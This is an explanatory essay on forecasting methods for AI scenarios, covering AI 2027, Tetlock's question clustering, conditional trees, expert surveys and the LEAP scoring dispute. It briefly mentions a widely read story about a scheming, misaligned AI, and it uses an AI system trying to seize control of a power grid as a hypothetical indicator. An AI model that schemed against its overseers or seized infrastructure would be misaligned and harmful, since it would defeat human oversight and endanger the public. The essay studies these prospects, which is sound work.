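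AI 2027 could influence officials in either direction, if it influences them at all. After reading about misaligned AI, they might slow development, or they might mainly remember that China is two months behind and speed it up. The authors clearly prefer the slowdown, but they can't control which part of the story readers act on.

AI systems might also learn from such stories, because developers train them on text from the internet. AI 2027 says that science-fiction tropes seem to influence how real systems behave, which could make a widely read story about a scheming AI slightly dangerous. However, the project has published a post saying it isn't worried about misalignment as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

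Sarma and colleagues call for comparing predictions with outcomes, and they also want independent researchers to challenge the main assumptions of models that shape expectations and investment in AI. They thank both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for comments on their report, so at least two of the opposing camps could help choose the tests. But comparing predictions with events gets harder if people act on the predictions. The AI 2027 team's forecast of November 2026 applies only if nobody substantially slows AI development, and the team's project now publishes proposals for slowing it. If governments adopt those proposals and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, and readers will have to judge from the months before the slowdown whether the world was on course to produce one.

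## Ways to attach probabilities to scenarios

*AI 2027* presented one detailed scenario, and its authors said elsewhere how likely they thought it was. Other researchers start with several possible futures, estimate how likely each one is, and update their estimates as events unfold. One of them is Philip Tetlock, whose Canadian exercise is among the best-known evidence against scenarios.

### Did Tetlock change his mind?

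In an appendix to their Delphi study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that Tetlock's books denounce expert judgment and scenario analysis, but that he "now supports their use" for forecasting AI. They think his support deserves extra weight because he had criticised both so strongly. Their evidence is his conversation with Nathan Labenz at an effective altruism conference in June 2019. The transcript is published as *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* (2019).

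The transcript supports only part of the claim. Tetlock showed slides about two AI futures, one in which AI disrupts white-collar work by 2040 or 2050 and one in which autonomous robots are widespread in war by 2025. For each future, experts had proposed short-term events that would be more likely if the world were heading toward it. He called this a useful way to connect short-term forecasts with long-term scenarios, though he didn't claim that the list of events was correct. He never mentioned scenario analysis by name or withdrew any earlier finding.

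He was more reserved about experts, saying they are really good at generating questions but he wasn't sure they are good at answering them. He also called it a misconception that he had ever thought experts useless, so by his own account his view changed less than Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest.

The 2019 proposal, which Tetlock supported, fits his earlier results quite well. In the Canadian exercise, experts rated a future as more likely just from imagining it in detail. Under the 2019 proposal, a scenario only suggests what to look for, and forecasters update its probability in response to events. *Superforecasting*, one of the books said to denounce scenarios, had already advised planners to imagine unpleasant surprises.

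### From a scenario to a cluster of questions

Tetlock calls this method "Bayesian question clustering", after Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. In 2017 he had proposed tournaments based on the same idea, which he called full-inference-cycle tournaments. In an ordinary tournament, the organisers write the questions and score only the answers. In the proposed kind, participants would also work out which short-term questions bear on a large, distant one, and use the answers to update their view of it. Tetlock applied for funding from the US intelligence agency that had sponsored his earlier tournament, but didn't get it.

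Scoblic and Tetlock made a similar recommendation to American policymakers in *A Better Crystal Ball*. A government would write several scenarios, draw a cluster of short-term questions from each, and use the answers to judge which future is approaching. Writing several scenarios keeps officials from considering only the future they expect, and the answers give them a reason to move away from a scenario that isn't coming true.

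The method relies on forecasters' skill at short range. In an interview from the same conference, 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock says that the best forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty. They are also fairly well calibrated on events that many clever people say are too unusual to assign probabilities to, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. But most of the questions in that research were about events no more than a year away. A cluster about AI in 2040 therefore has to consist mainly of questions about the next year or two, and forecasters need some other way to link those questions to 2040.

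An example with invented figures shows how that link works. A ministry has two scenarios for 2035. In "Steady", people still direct AI research, and in "Takeoff", AI systems do nearly all of it. The ministry gives Steady a 70 percent probability and Takeoff 30 percent. As an indicator, it picks whether a leading developer will let AI systems choose most of its experiments by the end of next year. Its experts put the probability that this happens at 20 percent if the world is heading for Steady and 60 percent if it is heading for Takeoff.

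| | Steady | Takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Futures in which the indicator appears | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | 32% |
| Futures in which it doesn't appear | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% | 68% |

If the indicator appears, only the futures in the middle row remain. Takeoff makes up 18 of their 32 points, so its probability rises from 30 to about 56 percent. If the indicator doesn't appear, Takeoff makes up 12 of the other 68 points, and its probability falls to about 18 percent.

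Many people forget to lower a scenario's probability when an expected development doesn't occur. Tetlock's slide on white-collar work included the automation of half of American accounting jobs by 2020, which didn't happen. Anyone who had raised the scenario's probability when the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players should then have lowered it. Tetlock said that AlphaGo's victory raised the probability only "a little bit", and that by 2019 this future seemed to be coming more slowly than some people had expected in 2015.

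The strength of an indicator is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it under one scenario divided by its probability under the alternative. In the ministry's example this is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3. The two strongest indicators on Tetlock's slide about robotic warfare were weaker. A walking robot completing an army navigation course by 2020 had a ratio of 2.5, and an unmanned aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by 2020 had a ratio of 2. Someone who gave the scenario a 10 percent probability would raise it to 22 percent if the robot succeeded, or to 18 percent if the aircraft won.

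If both events happened, multiplying the ratios would raise her probability to 36 percent. But this is correct only if, within each scenario, one event doesn't make the other more likely. A large increase in military research spending could cause both, and then the second event would add little evidence and 36 percent would be too high. Someone who multiplies the ratios for twenty related questions can become almost certain of a scenario because they counted one piece of evidence many times.

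Omitting a scenario can also distort the result. Suppose the ministry should have kept 10 percent for some other future in which the indicator has a probability of 0.9, leaving 63 percent for Steady and 27 percent for Takeoff. When the indicator appears, Takeoff rises to only 43 percent, and the omitted future rises from 10 to 24 percent. With only two scenarios, the ministry would attribute the entire increase to Takeoff.

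The method's biggest weakness is the source of its likelihood ratios. Tetlock told Labenz that experts in the subject specify them, but each ratio consists of two probability judgments, and Tetlock doubts that experts are good at judgments of this sort. If the ministry's experts should have said 0.4 for Steady instead of 0.2, Takeoff would rise to only 39 percent instead of 56. Superforecasters might do better. But when Labenz asked whether to trust their answers to questions such as how likely a war would be under a particular president, Tetlock replied that superforecasting wasn't yet ready for this and would need a dedicated group with varied political views.

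### Choosing questions that would change minds

A scenario can have hundreds of possible indicators, most of which would give a planner little information. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, developed a method for finding the informative ones and tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It published the results in its 2024 report *Conditional Trees*.

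The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about what would substantially change their minds about the risk. The interviews produced 75 questions. A conditional tree arranges such questions by date. Each answer leads to a different branch, with its own probabilities for the next question, and every branch ends with a probability of extinction. A path through the tree is therefore a short scenario with a probability attached to every step.

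To judge a question's value, a forecaster gives the probability of the event it asks about, and then the probability of extinction if the event happens and if it doesn't. The question is valuable if its answer is expected to move her estimate a long way. One simple measure is the expected square of that movement, which is also the amount by which she should expect her Brier score to improve. If *p* is her present estimate, *q* the probability of the event, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ her estimates after it happens or fails to happen, the value is

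*q*(*p*₁ − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)(*p*₀ − *p*)²

For the ministry's indicator, this is 0.32 × 0.26² + 0.68 × 0.12², or about 0.03. A question whose answer removed all the uncertainty would score 0.21, so by this measure the indicator removes roughly 15 percent of it.

More dramatic indicators are often worth less. Suppose the probability that an AI system tries to seize control of a power grid is 5 percent under Takeoff and 0.1 percent under Steady. The likelihood ratio is 50, so seeing an attempt would raise the probability of Takeoff from 30 to about 95 percent. But the ministry expects to see one less than 2 percent of the time, and not seeing one would hardly change its estimate. This indicator is worth about a fifth as much as the less dramatic one.

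Eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities for the Institute's comparison. By their estimates, the average question from the interviews was about nine times as valuable as the average of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The comparison favours the interviews, because people wrote the website questions for many purposes, not specifically to learn about extinction.

The comparison shows that interviews can produce questions forecasters consider informative, but not that those questions are in fact informative. If the eight superforecasters were wrong about how a particular accident or breakthrough relates to extinction, they gave that question the wrong value, and nobody can use the outcome to correct them before 2100. With so few raters, one person with unusual views could also greatly affect the average.

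### Asking experts for the probabilities

The most direct method is to describe several futures and ask experts how likely each one is. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee did this with attendees of three AI conferences in Stockholm and Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers.

The survey's five "scenarios of transformative AI" are levels of capability, without the causes and steps that a scenario usually includes. In three of them, AI systems can collectively do 50, 90 or 99 percent of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. In the other two, a single broadly capable system can do 90 or 99 percent of those tasks. For each scenario, respondents estimated the number of years until there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that it had arrived.

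| What AI can do (median answers, in years from 2018) | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many systems together, 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Many systems together, 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One system, 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Many systems together, 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One system, 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Asking people for three dates instead of one shows how unsure they are. For half of all tasks, the median respondent's range runs from 2023 to about 2047. Fifteen people gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers took to mean "never".

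The median forecasts are consistent in that a single system never arrives before a group of systems able to do the same share of tasks. The average forecasts give a 50 percent chance of one system doing 90 percent of tasks in about 61 years, but of many systems doing so in 65. This is inconsistent, because a single system that can do the work also counts as AI being able to do it. A few very large answers probably caused this, which is a good reason to prefer medians when reporting such surveys.

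The forecasts also varied with who answered. Attendees at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected every level of capability sooner than attendees at the two general conferences, and were surer of their dates. For a single system able to do 99 percent of tasks, the researchers' model puts their median less than half as far away as that of the other attendees, after adjusting for job, region and gender. People may attend such a conference because they already expect human-level AI soon. A planner who wants a 50 percent date for a scenario would get a very different one depending on which conference's attendees she asked.

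Experts can also give probabilities without working out what they imply. The survey showed respondents a graph on which the computing used to train notable AI systems had doubled every three and a half months. Together they put the chance of this continuing for ten years at more than 75 percent. That would mean about 34 doublings, so the largest training runs would use roughly 20 billion times as much computing. The trend in the graph implies almost elevenfold growth a year, whereas even the take-off scenario from the Centre for Future Generations assumes only 3.5-fold growth a year at first.

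### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. Its first survey, in the summer of 2025, included three descriptions of what AI systems might be able to do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses them that way. A capability counts only if it is reliable and costs no more than a human professional.

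In the slow-progress scenario, AI can review the literature on almost any topic as well as a capable doctoral student and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, but slowly. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

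Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert assigned 28 percent to slow progress and 23 percent to rapid progress, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress. An average of 23 percent could mean that every expert said 23 percent, or that a few were nearly certain of rapid progress while the rest gave it almost no chance. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

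*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the panel again answered a question about AI's overall importance, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts on average gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24 percent at level 9, and 11 percent at level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' expected level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's had hardly changed.

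The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top 10 percent on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Because the 2050 date is conditional on that agreement, the two medians together suggest roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), not an even chance.

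### Are the answers probabilities?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of panelists on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. It originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario, although it hadn't asked how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to the report on several grounds in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

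One objection is that the best-fitting scenario may still fit badly. Each description lists a dozen or more capabilities, and the chance that all of them arrive as described is much smaller than the chance that the description is the closest of the three. Panelists could not choose "none of these", so even a complete halt in AI progress would count as "slow". One of the report's authors replied that the experts understood this, but agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching". The 23 percent is the chance experts give that the scenario with AI-made cancer cures and prize-worthy novels will be the closest match, not the chance they give those achievements.

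Bouchard's other main point about the reporting was that a share of votes isn't a probability. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80 percent. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out what the question asks for. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *p*. She expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share *b* to choose it if progress isn't. The Institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

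*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

An expert estimating what share of a panel will report rapid progress might give rapid progress a probability of 23 percent. If she expects 85 percent of panelists to report it if it happens, and 20 percent to report it if it doesn't, she should answer 35 percent. An expert who has the same opinion of the panel but answers 23 percent gives rapid progress a probability of only about 5 percent. An expert's answer equals her probability if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, and otherwise only by coincidence.

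Bouchard illustrated the problem by asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. Under squared-error scoring, someone who thinks an eruption has a 51 percent chance should answer 51, rather than the 100 that the question seems to require, because the volcanologists will either all say yes or all say no and she doesn't know which. The Institute's question would therefore have worked fairly well for something as clear as an eruption, but it works badly for AI progress because panelists in 2030 may disagree about which description fits the same systems.

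All this assumes that participants worked out the best answer under the scoring rule, and many probably didn't. The descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One participant, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread the question. So some answers are likely to be probabilities and others predicted vote shares, and nobody can tell which are which.

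The Institute accepted the correction, and by December 2025 its report said the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The Institute defended the question because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict how colleagues will vote. He also argued that the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, which rest on several kinds of evidence. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but recommended asking for the probability directly and adding questions that can be scored.

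The Institute's 2026 question about general intelligence avoids part of the problem by asking for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer is a real probability, but it is still about what the panel will say. In titotal's example, somebody who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90 percent if progress were rapid and 20 percent if it weren't. She should therefore give that verdict a 36 percent chance. The question about Silver's scale is easier to interpret because the scale has levels above and below those that most people expect.

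Bouchard also thought that the slow scenario describes so much progress that it could have influenced people's answers. Readers who learn that robots loading dishwashers count as slow progress may raise their idea of what is normal. According to the report's author, other people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Later evidence weakens Bouchard's objection for software. METR estimated in May 2026 that the best model it had tested could do tasks of about three hours with 80 percent reliability, and the slow scenario requires only that AI handle about half of the eight-hour jobs. The objection is stronger for household robots, because forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect reliable general-purpose ones until 2032.

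The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates when the event is very unlikely. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the Institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as being struck by lightning. The report's author replied that this is a special problem of measuring small probabilities, but it affects anyone who wants to attach a probability to an AI catastrophe scenario. To find out how much the LEAP descriptions influenced people, the Institute would have to give different versions to randomly chosen groups. Its researchers say they are running such tests.

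### Reading scenarios off a map

Gruetzemacher's holistic framework gets probabilities from the map of technologies that judgmental distillation produces, instead of asking for a probability for each scenario. Planners receive the map's simulated arrival dates. The next forecasts commissioned address what the planners still need to know and the parts of the map that look weakest. The process then repeats with the new results.

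Gruetzemacher and colleagues count their simulation method and Tetlock's full-inference-cycle tournaments as the only two holistic frameworks for forecasting AI. The two differ mainly in direction. Tetlock starts from a distant future and looks for near-term signs of it, while Gruetzemacher starts from technologies close enough to forecast and calculates what could follow from them. Gruetzemacher's simulations can also include sudden jumps in progress, which an extrapolated trend would miss.

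A simulation of this kind could protect scenario writers from the errors in Tetlock's Canadian exercise. Suppose a computer simulates 10,000 possible futures, and both reliable long-term memory and dexterous robots arrive by 2030 in 2,500 of them. A scenario with both then has a probability of 25 percent. If the writer adds a strike by warehouse workers, the new scenario can't match any futures outside those 2,500, so the extra detail can't raise its probability. And because every simulated future contains exactly one combination of events, the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 100 percent.

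The computer ensures only that the probabilities are consistent. If experts expect dexterous robots too early, every scenario with such robots will get too high a probability. Experts in this framework also look at existing scenarios before they comment, so a vivid scenario could influence the dates they give unless the forecaster asks for the dates first.

### What anyone has scored

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these combinations gives accurate probabilities for long-range AI scenarios. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that neither holistic framework had been demonstrated in practice. Gruetzemacher's dissertation trials covered the mapping techniques, but Gruetzemacher could not check their accuracy.

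The 2018 conference survey included four questions to test its respondents, such as whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. Not all of the deadlines had passed when the researchers wrote the paper, so they instead identified everyone who had answered 0 or 100 percent to any of the four. Of 157 experts, 41 had done so, which suggests that many weren't used to thinking in probabilities. It remained unclear whether this made their long-range forecasts worse. The survey's median five-year forecast, that AI could do 40 percent of human tasks by 2023, is hard to score because respondents disagreed even about the share it could do in 2018, with answers covering the whole possible range.

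LEAP is in a better position, because most of its questions have clear answers and many resolve soon. In the spring 2026 survey, the panel predicted the longest software task that any AI system would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model, with more than seven months of the year left. Unless progress almost stopped, all three groups were too cautious on this question. One such miss is weak evidence about the scenarios for 2030, but several misses in the same direction would be a reason to move probability from the slow-progress scenario to the rapid one.

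Forecasts about what would happen under particular conditions are harder to check, because history happens only once. The US intelligence agency behind Tetlock's earlier tournament therefore sponsored a competition set in the computer game *Civilization V*, where researchers can rerun history with one thing changed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tetlock gave his early impression that experts on the game didn't necessarily forecast it well, while some people who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. If the same is true of AI, the experts who can name the best indicators may not be the right people to judge their strength. But Tetlock acknowledged that it takes a "leap of faith" to think that skill in simulated worlds carries over to the real one.

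A good record on short-term questions would not solve this problem. In the ministry's example, the overall forecast for the indicator was 32 percent, a weighted average of 20 percent under Steady and 60 percent under Takeoff. A colleague who thinks the indicator is unrelated to either scenario could also forecast 32 percent, with the same figure under both. The two forecasts would get the same Brier score whatever happened. But if the indicator appeared, the ministry would raise its probability of Takeoff from 30 to 56 percent, while the colleague would keep hers at 30. Testing who was right would require many such pairs of forecasts, and a wait until it was clear which scenarios had come true.
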